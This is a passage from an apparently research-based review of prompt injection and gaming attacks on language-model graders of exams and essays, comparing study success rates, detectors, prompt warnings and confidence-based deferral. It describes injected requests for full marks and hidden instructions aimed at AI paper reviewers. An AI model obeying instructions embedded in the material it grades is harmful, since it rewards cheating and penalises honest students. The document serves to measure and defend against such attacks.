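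The model failed in two ways. When a text was nearly empty, it sometimes constructed a correct explanation from the reference answer and credited the student with it, much as GPT-4 did in the medical study. In other cases, it treated a claim about the answer's quality as the student's own comment and gave partial credit. Only the second kind of failure depends on a message to the grader. Deng and colleagues call the model resilient to prompt injection, but they tested only texts that contained no real answer.

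Karjus and colleagues kept the text of 100 ninth-grade essays from Estonia's trial exam and added the same instruction to each. GPT-4.1 then graded every essay on nine criteria, each worth up to 3 points, using a prompt with no protection against injected instructions. The essays gained an average of 6.43 points out of 27, with gains ranging from 2 to 16.

Karjus and colleagues describe most of the gains as small, which is hard to reconcile with an average gain of almost a quarter of the scale. GPT-4.1 gave an average score of about 17.8 across the whole ninth-grade trial. If the 100 essays were typical, their scores could have risen by about 9.2 points on average, and they rose by roughly 70% of that. The average gain was also more than twice the model's usual error on these essays, 2.94 points.

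The test was small, as the researchers acknowledge. It covered one model and one instruction, and it used essays, which leave more to a grader's judgement than short answers do. The grader also received the instruction nine times per essay, once for each criterion, and a system that gives a single overall mark might respond differently. The test is still good evidence that an unprotected grader can be badly misled, but it doesn't show how often this would happen with other models.

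Three studies of attack methods reached similar conclusions with other graders. *Important** You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks had an average success rate of 56.9% across five graders. *GradingAttack* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulation could make seven open-source graders return a result the attacker chose. In *When AI Is Fooled* (2025), all six chatbots tested inflated the grades of manipulated exam answers.

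*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, with about 40,000 grading trials. Prompt injection had a negligible effect on most frontier models, the most capable available at the time, although Gemini 3 Pro was an exception on a set of longer papers. Older and smaller models such as GPT-4o mini were highly susceptible.

### What each study counted as success

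Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers gave the graders and what they counted as a success.

| Study | What the grader received | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | A fixed text in place of the answer | A label of correct or partially correct |
| Karjus and colleagues | A real essay with an injection | No success rate, only points gained |
| Li, Filippov and colleagues | A real answer with an injection | Any rise in the score |
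| *GradingAttack* | Answers by students and AI models, with manipulation | The result that the attacker chose |
| *When AI Is Fooled* | A real exam answer with an injection | A grade at or above a set boundary |

Replacing the answer with a fixed text tests whether a student who writes nothing of substance can pass. The grader only has to recognise that the text doesn't answer the question, which is usually easy. When an injection is added to a real answer, the grader has something to give credit for, and the injection can succeed by changing a few borderline decisions. Qwen rejected more than 90% of the fixed texts, but that is weak evidence of how it would grade a half-right answer with the same injection. Both cases matter to a school, but students are probably more often tempted to add an injection to a real answer, since most of them know something about the question.

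The definition of success can change a result just as much. Suppose two graders mark the same 100 answers out of 10, with a pass mark of 5, before and after someone adds an injection. The first grader gives 60 of the answers one extra mark, which lifts eight of them from 4 to 5. The second raises eight answers from 4 to 10 and leaves the other marks unchanged. If any rise counts as success, the success rate is 60% for the first grader and 8% for the second. If only a new pass counts, it is 8% for both. The average gains are also similar, at 0.6 and 0.48 marks.

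In a real example, Khatore and colleagues scored the same answers in two ways. In the first, the grader judged only whether an answer matched the reference, and a manipulation succeeded if it changed the verdict from wrong to correct. In the second, the grader gave a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and any increase counted as a success. The next table shows the results for answers that listed several possibilities, with GPT-4.1 mini as the grader. The last column gives the change in the average score on the finer scale, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A negative figure means the manipulated answers scored lower.

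| Answers written by | Type of question | Wrong to correct | Any rise | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Conceptual | 3.8% | 34.9% | −0.04 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Calculation | 1.1% | 32.6% | −0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Conceptual | 2.8% | 41.5% | +0.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Calculation | 1.1% | 48.9% | +0.06 |

In the second row, almost a third of the attempts count as successes, but the manipulation lowered scores considerably on average, so a student who used it could expect to lose marks. In the last row, the success rate is close to half, but the average barely changed. Khatore and colleagues conclude that a correct-or-incorrect decision is more robust. That may be true, but a finer scale would produce more small rises in score even if the grader were equally hard to mislead.

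Studies also differ in which answers they include. An answer that already has full marks can't gain any, so including such answers lowers the success rate. *When AI Is Fooled* did not try to raise grades that were already in the top category, while Li, Filippov and colleagues divide the number of raised grades by all attempts. *GradingAttack* defines its success rate as the share of outputs that contain the result the attacker wanted, whether or not the grader would have given that result anyway. Some of its attacks also tried to get correct answers marked wrong, which no student would want for their own work.

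Li, Filippov and colleagues also object that *GradingAttack* assumes attackers know more about the question and the system than a student in an exam usually would. A result obtained with that knowledge is more relevant to someone with access to the grading system than to an examinee with one attempt.

The choice of model probably explains much of the remaining difference. The five graders behind the 56.9% average were GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, none of which was its developer's most capable model. *GradingAttack* used open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Wanjura and colleagues found resistance mainly in frontier models and high susceptibility in small ones, which is fairly consistent with the high success rates. Schools often choose small models because they are cheap or can run on the school's own computers, so the results for small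 models remain relevant to them.

Model size explains only part of this vulnerability. Gemini 3 Pro was a leading model but was still vulnerable on longer papers, and GPT-4.1, a large model, inflated the scores of the Estonian essays. A school therefore can't assume that a capable model will ignore instructions in an answer.

### Regrading noise

Language models often give a slightly different score when they grade the same answer again. If a study counts any rise in score as a success at misleading the grader, some of those rises would have happened without any manipulation.

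Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, measured how much scores vary between runs. Three models, which they call GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen, each graded 996 SciEntsBank answers three times. The models scored five aspects of each answer from 0 to 4, and the answer's score was the average of the five. This gives 21 possible scores, so small differences are easy to see.

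If a second grading is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, the share of answers that rise by chance is

$$\frac{1 - \text{exact repeat agreement}}{2}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to the reported figures.

| Model | Exact repeat agreement | Average change between runs | Rises expected without manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 36% | 0.24 | 32% |
| Qianwen | 41% | 0.21 | 30% |
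| DeepSeek | 72% | 0.10 | 14% |

A student who did nothing to mislead the GPT grader would still "succeed" about a third of the time. Yet the scores are very consistent by the usual standard. The intraclass correlation between single runs was 0.94 or higher for all three models, because most score changes between runs are tiny compared with the differences between answers.

These rates would be lower on a typical 0-to-3 rubric, where a small change of judgement often leaves the score the same, so they can't simply be subtracted from another study's success rate. But they show why a study that counts any rise in score as a success also needs to grade the same answers again, unchanged, for comparison.

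Li, Filippov and colleagues partly accounted for grading noise. They graded each answer five times, averaged the results and tested whether the average gain differed from zero. Random rises and falls tend to cancel out in the average gain, but they can still affect the success rate, and the paper doesn't report how often scores rise from regrading alone. Noise can't explain all of the 56.9% success rate, because chance rises can't exceed 50% if falls are equally likely. It is unclear how much of the rate would remain after a comparison with regrading alone.

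*When AI Is Fooled* compares each chatbot's grade for an answer containing an injection with its grade for the same answer without one. The grade without the injection also determined which answers counted as failing. Some of those answers will have received an unusually low grade by chance, and they would tend to score higher when graded again even without an injection. This effect is unlikely to explain the whole increase, but it makes the measured gains somewhat too large.

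The Estonian result is the least affected by random variation in grading. The main text reports no regrading of unchanged essays, but random variation would have lowered some scores and raised others, and all 100 essays gained at least 2 points. It could have changed individual gains without much affecting the average.

Khatore and colleagues avoided noise by switching off the randomness in the model's output, as did *GradingAttack*. The same text then usually gets the same score. Even so, adding any text to an answer can shift its score slightly, whatever the text says. A better comparison would add a harmless passage of similar length to the same answers. Walsh and Ivan's padding comes close to this, and it moved the average score by no more than 0.02 points. However, they do not report how many individual scores rose, which is needed to judge a success rate.

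### What students and authors have tried

There is much less evidence about what people do when a real grade is at stake. ArtsJournal's *Students Figured Out AI Was Grading Their Work* quotes a report by The Verge in which a student says entering words relevant to the question would have been enough for full marks. The student usually wrote something "at least semi-coherent" anyway, because a bare list of keywords felt shabby. Higgins and colleagues warned about this weakness in 2014, and the students found it without any technical knowledge. The account does not establish how many students used it or how many marks they gained.

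Students have also tried to manipulate language models, sometimes at their teacher's invitation. OpenAI's *the assignment was to hack the grader* describes an assignment in which students had to influence a grading chatbot and received whatever final grade it gave them. Some were persistent or described how hard they had worked, while others used prompt injection. The instructor, Dr. Bent, gives the example of a student who asks for an A, receives 75 and pushes the chatbot to 78. Students in an exam usually can't argue with the grader like this, and those in Bent's course had permission, so the exercise is better evidence of how inventive students can be than of how many would cheat.

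The course that Chiang and colleagues studied is closer to ordinary use, because some of its students gamed the grader on normal assignments. But the students had access to the grader, so they had more chances than most examinees to find out what worked.

People outside schools have tried prompt injection on their own initiative. Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* relays a report of 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers. Their lead authors came from 14 institutions in several countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. A researcher who wants a good review is in much the same position as a student who wants a good mark, but probably knows more about language models. The count is probably too low, since it leaves out cases nobody noticed, and it doesn't show whether the instructions changed any reviews.

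There appears to be no published estimate of how often students attempt prompt injection in graded exams, and no documented case of a coaching service teaching it. Coaching in older tricks, such as using stock phrases or listing several answers, seems more plausible because they require no knowledge of the grader and look like ordinary exam technique. Walsh and Ivan note that memorised phrases are already common in answers to tests like theirs.

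## Why a high agreement figure can hide successful gaming

Agreement is an average over the answers in a sample, so each kind of answer affects it only in proportion to how common it is there, and a kind that is missing has no effect, however badly the grader handles it. This is why the medical board's grader, in the test by Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues, could do almost perfectly on real answers and still accept many of the mixed diagnoses, which did not appear among the real answers.

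### How averaging dilutes gaming

Suppose a grader wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the ordinary answers that deserve no credit. If students manipulate a share $a$ of the undeserving answers, and a share $s$ of those attempts succeed, the overall false-positive rate is

$$(1-a)f + as$$

Suppose a grader marks 1,000 answers, 600 correct and 400 incorrect. It wrongly rejects 5% of the correct answers and wrongly accepts 5% of the unmanipulated incorrect ones. The table shows what happens when students manipulate none, 50 or all of the incorrect answers and half of the attempts succeed.

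| | No gaming | 50 answers gamed | All 400 gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answers accepted | 20 | 42.5 | 200 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 10.6% | 50% |
| Exact agreement | 95% | 92.8% | 77% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Share of passes that are undeserved | 3% | 7% | 26% |

In the middle column, $a$ is 50/400, or 0.125, and the false-positive rate is 0.875 × 0.05 + 0.125 × 0.5. Kappa drops by only 0.05, to 0.85, which many examiners would be happy with. Yet the students who gamed their answers passed half the time, ten times as often as other students who didn't deserve to pass. They wrote 5% of the answers but received 25 of the 42.5 undeserved passes.

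A reader also can't tell from a kappa of 0.85 what caused it. The same grader would score 0.85 without any gaming if its ordinary errors rose from 5% to 7.25% on each side. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* makes the general point that agreement statistics can't establish the amount or type of inaccuracy. In a small trial, the drop might not be noticeable, because with 200 answers a kappa of 0.90 has a margin of error of about 0.06 in either direction.

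Gaming on the scale of the last column would be obvious only if people marked those answers too. A school that has handed its marking to a model may have no human marks for comparison, and will keep quoting the 0.90 from its original trial.

Kappa can be a poor guide to false positives even when nobody is gaming the grader. Zhao and Li also turned their three models' scores into correct/incorrect decisions, with 3 out of 4 as the threshold. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy they report.

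| Model | Cohen's kappa | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.59 | 69% | 10% |
| DeepSeek | 0.58 | 71% | 12% |
| Qianwen | 0.49 | 50% | 6% |

Qianwen has the lowest kappa because it rejected half of the correct answers, but it also accepted the fewest wrong ones. A school that chose by kappa would pick GPT and get nearly twice as many false positives as with Qianwen. Zhao and Li break the scores down by kind of answer, and GPT gave irrelevant answers an average of 1.55 and contradictory ones 1.48. Both averages are well below the threshold, but they don't show how many individual answers scored above it.

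### Students adapt to the grader

The share of students who game their answers, $a$, can change once they learn how the marking works. The Independent reports that a boy using Edgenuity, an online learning platform for secondary schools, received 50 out of 100 within seconds on his first short-answer homework, and that trying other responses revealed that the software checked for keywords. According to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*, students and parents learned to supply those keywords, and some got full marks by copying the question. Neither account gives the number who did so, and a language model would be harder to fool this way. But answers written before the discovery would have been a poor guide to answers written after it.

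*Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) describes a similar change that Pearson has followed over many years in PTE Academic, an English test used for university entry and for permanent residency in Australia. When the test began in 2009, its scoring rules gave zero to off-topic responses, and early research found that the software identified these well. As more decisions came to depend on the test, the coaching industry grew, and candidates began memorising texts that they could adapt to almost any topic. These texts became sophisticated enough that both the software and expert markers accepted them as relevant. The early research may have been right about the responses it examined, but candidates had since stopped writing responses like those.

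In 2022 Pearson added software to detect memorised texts, and candidates adapted again. Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, report that the detection rate jumped with each new release and then declined until the next. A decline could mean that fewer candidates were gaming the test, so the researchers inspected recent responses and social media. They concluded that candidates had switched to new texts. They withheld the percentages and dates, so readers can't tell how quickly this happened. The software also improved online advice, which increasingly warned that a memorised text was not enough and that candidates had to address the question in correct English.

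PTE Academic provides the best evidence here of a whole population adapting to an automated grader, although its essays and spoken responses are longer than short answers and its candidates have unusually strong reasons to look for an advantage. Some of the adaptation was misguided. Hughes and Clesham mention candidates whose coaches had told them to speak robotically or unnaturally fast because the software supposedly preferred it. Following such advice may not raise scores, but it makes responses less like those that developers used to validate the grader.

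Controlled evidence is scarcer. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), students on a programming course received different information about how their work would be graded, but the same automatic tests scored everyone. The information had no detectable effect on scores. However, 62 of the 84 students who expected automatic grading on the second exercise scored exactly 100, which left almost no room for an effect to appear. As stated in the paper, the result does not show that incentives leave students' code unchanged.

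In tutoring software, gaming means getting through the exercises without engaging with the material. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) notes that the software's design appears to influence gaming more than the students' characteristics do. If the same is true of grading, a class that never tried to trick its teacher might still try to trick a model.

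Standard checks on a sample could easily miss such a change. ETS, the American testing organisation, recommends in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* that developers who rely on older data compare the older and current populations, for instance by the mix of subgroups or the distribution of human ratings. But the same students can adopt a new tactic without changing the mix of subgroups. The grader's own pass rate wouldn't be much help either. In the worked example, 50 gamed answers raise it from 59% to 61%, which a teacher could easily attribute to a slightly better year.

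### When rare gaming matters

Rare gaming does little harm to the accuracy of feedback on a whole class. In the worked example, 60% of the answers are really correct, and the grader marks 59% as correct without gaming and 61% with 50 gamed answers. A teacher deciding whether to go over the topic again would make the same decision either way. But if all 400 students who didn't know the answer gamed it, the grader would mark 77% of the answers as correct, and the teacher might well move on.

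The reply fails when the score certifies an individual. An employer or a patient relies on one person's result, and accurate scores for everyone else don't help if that one is wrong. The advantage from gaming also grows over a whole test. With the 5% error rates above, a student who knows four answers on a ten-question test with a pass mark of six will pass about 3% of the time by answering honestly. If the student games the other six questions, with an even chance of success on each, the pass rate rises to 84%, assuming the attempts succeed or fail independently. If the tactic worked on either all six or none, the figure would be about 50%, which is still far too high for a certificate.

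Ranking fails for a different reason, because gaming harms other students. If 100 students compete for ten scholarships and three of them game their way into the top ten, three students who earned a place lose it, even if the grader marked the other 97 perfectly. Raising the standard for everyone doesn't fix this, because it shuts out honest students near the line along with those who gamed the grader.

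People also have the most reason to game tests used for certification and selection, so the assumption that gaming is rare is least safe where being wrong would do the most harm. *Managing What We Can Measure* (Higgins and Heilman, 2014) argued that testing organisations must investigate how susceptible automated scoring is to gaming as they use it for more consequential purposes.

### What a validation report should add

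A report on a grader should give the false-positive rate for each kind of manipulation, separately from agreement on ordinary answers. The formula extends easily to several kinds:

$$\left(1-\sum_i a_i\right)f + \sum_i a_i s_i$$

Developers can measure each success rate $s_i$ before anyone uses the grader, but they can only guess how many students will try each tactic. A report that lists the success rates lets a school use its own guesses instead. ETS already recommends something close to this in its guidance, which is to evaluate atypical responses, such as canned or off-topic ones, separately from the general evaluation, and to feed known examples into the system during testing.

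The basic method is older than today's language models. *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019) is a patent on a procedure that scores a set of responses with a scoring engine and then transforms each response. *SteadyEval* (Anghel, Craciun and colleagues, 2026) tested 428 answers from two university exams, in machine learning and computer networking, as written and with four kinds of prompt injection. With no protection, a small open model gave the manipulated answers an average of about 1.2 points more on a scale of 1 to 10. The study reports this increase separately from the model's error against human marks on the clean answers, as a validation report should. For an exam with a pass mark, the report should also state how many failing answers passed after manipulation.

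The number of test answers also matters. If a grader rejects all 60 manipulated answers of one kind, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 rejections in a row. Pasting one text under 300 different questions doesn't produce 300 independent tests.

These rates apply to one model with one prompt, so developers need to measure them again whenever either changes. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 raised the average mark by 45 points, and moving on to 4.6 lowered it by 133. A school may not be able to avoid such changes by keeping the old version, since the provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from the researcher's account partway through the study. Sunkavalli also paraphrased the rubric, which changed the models' ranking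 from harshest to most lenient only a little on the Portuguese essays but considerably on a set of English ones.

Repeating a test like this takes few essays. Rescoring the same 20 would usually have caught four of the five version changes in the study, and about 100 would have caught the smallest, a shift of 19 points. But honest essays can show only whether a model has become harsher or more lenient. An update could make the model easier to fool without changing the average mark, so the fixed set should also include answers written to fool it. Pearson's experience suggests adding new kinds of these answers regularly, because students won't keep using the old ones.

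A grader also needs a new test after its marks are adjusted. At a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite marked so harshly that 56% of all the essays in Sunkavalli's test failed despite a passing human mark. An adjustment based on 100 human-marked essays made the grader much fairer overall, cutting those wrong failures to 10%, but it also raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%.

The report should also show how human markers score the same manipulated answers when they aren't told which ones are manipulated. A false-positive rate of 10% is bad if people accept 1% of these answers, but fairly good if they accept 20%. People do miss some kinds of gaming. In Pearson's validation work, two human markers agreed on whether a response was gamed for 76.5% of 2,000 essays and 82.3% of 1,000 spoken responses. Samant and colleagues explain that markers often give the candidate the benefit of the doubt when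 they first see a memorised text, and recognise it only after seeing nearly the same words several times. Human markers would probably do much better against prompt injection, since they have no reason to obey an instruction in a student's answer. The report has to compare people and models separately for each kind of manipulation, because one overall human figure would hide that difference.

The choice of answers can bias this comparison. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of how to evaluate language models as judges, points out that selecting items on which human raters disagree tends to lower their measured agreement. It therefore uses one group of raters to sort the items and another to make the comparison. A developer who tested human markers only on answers that had fooled the grader would instead bias the comparison in the humans' favor. The grader's false-positive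 rate on those answers would be 100% by construction, so almost any human marker would look better.

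## Tests of defences and human review

After measuring how often a grader accepts manipulated answers, developers can add a defence and measure again. Researchers have tested extra training, warnings in the grader's instructions, and separate software that screens answers. A defence can also do harm, for instance by rejecting honest answers that look like manipulated ones. A more common safeguard is to send answers to a person when the grader's confidence in its score seems low. Researchers designed this safeguard to catch ordinary mistakes, and there is very little evidence on whether it catches manipulation.

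### Training on gamed answers

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues retrained the medical board's matching grader on simulated attempts to game it, all labelled incorrect. The grader copies the label of the closest stored answer, so an answer that lists two diagnoses should now tend to match a stored list labelled incorrect.

In the first experiment, the team trained the grader on 70% of the gamed answers of each kind and tested it on the rest. In the second, the team left one kind out of training and tested the grader on that kind. The table gives the false-positive rates. For the last column, the team combined the grader with four medical language models, using a regression to weight their outputs.

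| Kind of answer | No defence | Trained on all three kinds | Tested kind left out | Left out, models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words taken from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Right and wrong diagnoses together | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 6.8% |

The results with one kind left out of training matter more for the future, because examinees may well try something the board didn't think of. Training on the other two kinds helped a great deal when the omitted kind was summaries or mixed diagnoses, but not at all when it was copied words.

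Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues conclude that training on the most successful kinds of gaming protects best, but their figures don't fit this very well. The largest fall, from 43.5% to 6.7%, came when they left out the most successful kind, mixed diagnoses, and including it did nothing to stop copied words. The number of examples may matter more. Copied words made up 14,657 of the 15,814 gamed answers, so training without them used at most 1,157 examples, while training without mixed diagnoses used more than 15,000. An experiment with equal numbers of each kind would test whether the kind or the number of examples matters more.

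The 4.1% acceptance rate for mixed diagnoses is based on roughly 175 test answers, of which the grader accepted seven, so the true rate could be between 2% and 8%. The training and test answers also appear to come from the same 71 questions. A new question would probably need its own simulated answers, and the team describes training on several kinds of gaming as complex and computationally demanding.

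The effect on honest examinees is less clear. The team reports only that F1 on real answers stayed at 0.98. Because that figure is rounded to two decimal places, it could mean anywhere from about 3 to 5 wrong decisions for every 100 correct answers accepted, so errors could have risen by more than half without changing it. F1 also doesn't separate wrong rejections, the likely side effect, from wrong acceptances. For example, an answer that gives two names for the same disease looks much like a list of two diagnoses. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues warn that this kind of training could penalise legitimate variety in language, especially among non-native speakers.

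### Warnings in the grader's instructions

A developer can also tell a prompted model to ignore any instructions it finds in an answer. This needs no training and only a few extra sentences in the prompt. Li, Filippov and colleagues tested four such warnings on their five graders, with 100 real answers to each of 30 questions. Some described the injections used in the test, and others mentioned no particular kind. The warnings changed the scores of honest answers by less than 1%.

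The benefit was modest. The next table averages results over the study's three kinds of injection and counts any rise in score as a success. Gains are percentages of the full scale, so a 9% gain would be 0.9 marks out of 10.

| Grader | Success rate with a warning | Average gain with a warning | Success rate with a detector | Average gain with a detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 9% | 8% | 2% |
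| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 18% | 21% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 44% | 17% | 9% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 27% | 12% | 3% |

With a warning, the injections' success rate averages 44% across the five graders, compared with 57% without any defence. Claude was the only grader for which injections did little to raise scores once the warning was added, and two of the three kinds slightly lowered its scores on average.

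The position of a warning may matter. In a case study of Qwen3 4B, Li, Filippov and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its prompt when it produces its output. A warning before the student's answer, marking what followed as text to grade, cut attention to the injected instruction by 54.5%. Two warnings placed after the answer cut it by about 28% and 32%. Attention is only an indirect sign of what determines a score, and the case study covers one small model, but moving a warning is easy.

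### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is a separate model that screens each answer for injected instructions before the grader scores it. The best one in the same study, PIGuard, caught 93.9% of the most familiar kind of injection, 88.0% of the second kind and 78.1% of the least familiar. Another detector caught 95.8% of the most familiar kind, but only 6.5% of the second and 3.3% of the least familiar. A supplier that tests its detector only on familiar injections could therefore report a high catch rate even if the detector misses nearly all others.

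With PIGuard in place, the success rate ranged from 0.5% to 23%, depending on the grader and the kind of injection. These figures are based on giving every flagged answer the score it had before the injection. In a real exam no such score exists, so someone has to remove the injected text and grade the answer again, or mark it by hand.

This assumption also favours the detector in the comparison with warnings, because flagged answers keep their old scores, while regraded answers can score higher by chance. The detector's lead is too large for this to explain all of it, but the real gap is probably somewhat smaller than the one in the table.

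Most exam answers are honest, so even a low false-alarm rate can flag many innocent students. Li, Filippov and colleagues don't state that rate, but their other figures are enough to calculate it. For the most familiar kind of injection, 99.6% of the answers PIGuard flagged were manipulated, and the reported accuracy implies equal numbers of honest and manipulated answers. PIGuard must therefore have flagged about 0.4% of the honest answers.

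If a share $a$ of all answers is manipulated, the detector catches a share $R$ of those, and it flags a share $F$ of the honest answers, then the share of its alarms that are right is

$$\frac{aR}{aR + (1-a)F}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 answers.

| Manipulated answers | Caught | Missed | Honest answers flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 38 | 20% |
| 100 | 94 | 6 | 37 | 72% |
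| 1,000 | 939 | 61 | 34 | 97% |

Nearly every alarm was correct in the study, where half the answers were manipulated. With 100 manipulated answers in 10,000, more than a quarter of the alarms would be false, and with 10, four out of five would be. Nobody knows which row is closest to a normal exam. The false-alarm rate of 0.4% is also uncertain, because it is based on only about 11 false alarms among 3,000 honest answers.

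The harm from false alarms depends on what the school does with flagged answers. In the middle row, a teacher who checks them all would read 131 answers, or 1.3% of the total, which is little work for catching 94 of the 100 manipulated ones. But if the software rejects flagged answers automatically, as in the design that Li, Filippov and colleagues describe, 37 students who had not manipulated their answers would lose their marks.

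A prompt-injection detector of this kind also misses gaming that contains no instructions, such as a list of two diagnoses or a string of words from the question. A school needs a separate defence against those answers.

### Sending uncertain answers to a person

Deferral requires some measure of how likely a score is to be right. One option is to grade the same answer several times and see whether the scores agree. Deng and colleagues ran Qwen 2.5-72B ten times on each SciEntsBank answer and accepted the most common label only if enough runs produced it. With two labels, raising the required share from 55% to 95%, which means all ten runs, increased accuracy on the accepted answers from 77.4% to 81.1%. Coverage, the share of answers scored automatically, fell from 98.2% to 85.6%.

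The vote was fairly good at finding doubtful answers. The figures imply that the model had been right on only about 52% of the answers that the stricter rule withheld. However, 16 of every 100 answers still received a wrong automatic score, down from 22, and the vote required ten runs per answer.

Asking the model how sure it is costs much less. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested three measures of confidence on seven open models: the model's own rating from 1 to 10, the probability it gave to its verdict, and the agreement among five runs. The models' own ratings came closest to their real accuracy, with an average gap of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.23 for repeated runs and 0.24 for the probabilities. Even so, if a school accepted errors in at most 5% of the automatic scores, the best runs in the study could have scored only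 about 11% to 20% of the answers.

A measure can do better if it also uses human marks. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, combined all three signals with the length of the answer and how much human marks varied among similar answers. They fitted this combination on about 456 human-marked SciEntsBank answers. Deferring the least certain 40% of the remaining answers raised accuracy on the rest from 70.4% to about 90%.

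By the same arithmetic, the model had been right on only about 41% of the deferred answers, so reversing all its verdicts on them would have been more accurate than keeping them. The combined measure seems to have learned from the human marks where the model tends to be wrong, so it works partly as an additional grader.

*CHiLLER* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) tested deferral on a Swedish master's course in data mining. The system calculates the model's probability for each possible mark and defers the answer to the teacher if the highest probability is below 50%. The teacher received 29 of 180 test answers, including 9 of the 12 that the model had misgraded by two marks or more. Raising the threshold to 60% would have caught 11 of the 12, but the teacher would have had to mark 53 answers.

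These results required a lot of human marking. Of the exam's 976 answers, the team used 657 teacher-marked answers to adapt the model and another 139 to adjust its confidence. With the 29 deferred answers, a teacher would have marked 825, leaving 151 to the software. In a larger exam, the initial marking could be a smaller share of the total. A smaller first batch might also be enough, but the study didn't test one. Skipping the initial marking is risky, because confidence levels set on earlier years' exams were too high for this one. *CHiL(L)Grader* (2026), an earlier paper on the same method, reports that the method could score 35% to 65% of the answers in three datasets with a QWK of at least 0.80.

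Netresearch describes a similar trade-off for 1,056 answers from an undergraduate course on version control, software that tracks changes to files. When the system accepted only high-confidence scores, it covered 80% of the answers and agreed with the human marks on 94.0% of them. When all eight models had to agree, it covered 61% of the answers and matched the human marks on 97.8% of those. Netresearch sells grading software and is describing its own team's work.

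The last column of the next table shows how many wrong scores would reach students without a person having read the answer.

| Study and rule | Scored automatically | Correct, of those | Wrong automatic scores per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, two labels, loosest vote | 98% | 77% | 22 |
| Deng and colleagues, two labels, strictest vote | 86% | 81% | 16 |
| Deng and colleagues, five labels, loosest vote | 93% | 59% | 38 |
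| Deng and colleagues, five labels, strictest vote | 54% | 64% | 19 |
| Cong and colleagues, 40% deferred | 60% | 90% | 6 |
| Raikote and colleagues, 50% threshold | 84% | 82% | 15 |
| Netresearch, high confidence | 80% | 94% | 5 |
| Netresearch, eight models agree | 61% | 98% | 1 |

The tasks differ too much for the table to rank the methods. In the Swedish course, for instance, nearly all the remaining errors were of a single mark. But in several of these studies, grades given with apparent confidence still contained more errors than most examiners would accept.

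### Confident scores for manipulated answers

Low confidence is a useful warning only if the grader's confidence tends to drop when it is wrong, and often it doesn't. In the tests by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, all five runs agreed on 89.5% of verdicts, although average accuracy was only about 70% to 78%. Even if every split verdict was wrong, more than half of the errors must have come from unanimous verdicts.

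The problem is likely to be worse with manipulation, because every run reads the same manipulated text. Repeated grading shows how much a score depends on randomness in the model's output, but an error caused by the input can be the same in every run. *What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026) describes an example without manipulation, from a study of handwritten physics exams. Software converted the handwriting to text, and a model then scored the text ten times. When the conversion contained an error, all ten scores could agree closely and still be wrong.

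A unanimous vote across repeated grading runs is a good defence against unreliable injections but a poor one against those that nearly always work. Suppose an injection gets a wrong answer marked correct with probability $q$ in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that all $n$ runs mark it correct is then $q^n$. With ten runs, an injection that works half the time would pass the vote about once in a thousand attempts, one that works 80% of the time would pass 11% of the time, and one that works 99% of the time would pass 90% of the time.

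The other measures of confidence have a similar weakness. A model that follows an instruction to award full marks may also report that it is certain, since it writes both statements after reading the same text. The probabilities it assigns to the possible marks can also mislead. Raikote and colleagues correct these probabilities by dividing the model's raw scores for the marks by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on ordinary answers. If there are two possible marks and the raw score for one is 10 units higher on this logarithmic scale, the model's confidence is 99.995%. Dividing by 2 lowers it to 99.3%, which is still above any threshold a teacher would be likely to use.

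Only one of these deferral studies, by Raikote and colleagues, reports a test of the method on a manipulated answer. A version of the grader without enough training on the course gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer containing a request for full marks. The system would have accepted this score without sending it to the teacher. Raikote and colleagues don't report how many such answers they tried or how the fully trained version responded, so the result shows that deferral can fail, but not how often. Deng and colleagues tested both a ten-run vote and manipulated answers, but in separate experiments.

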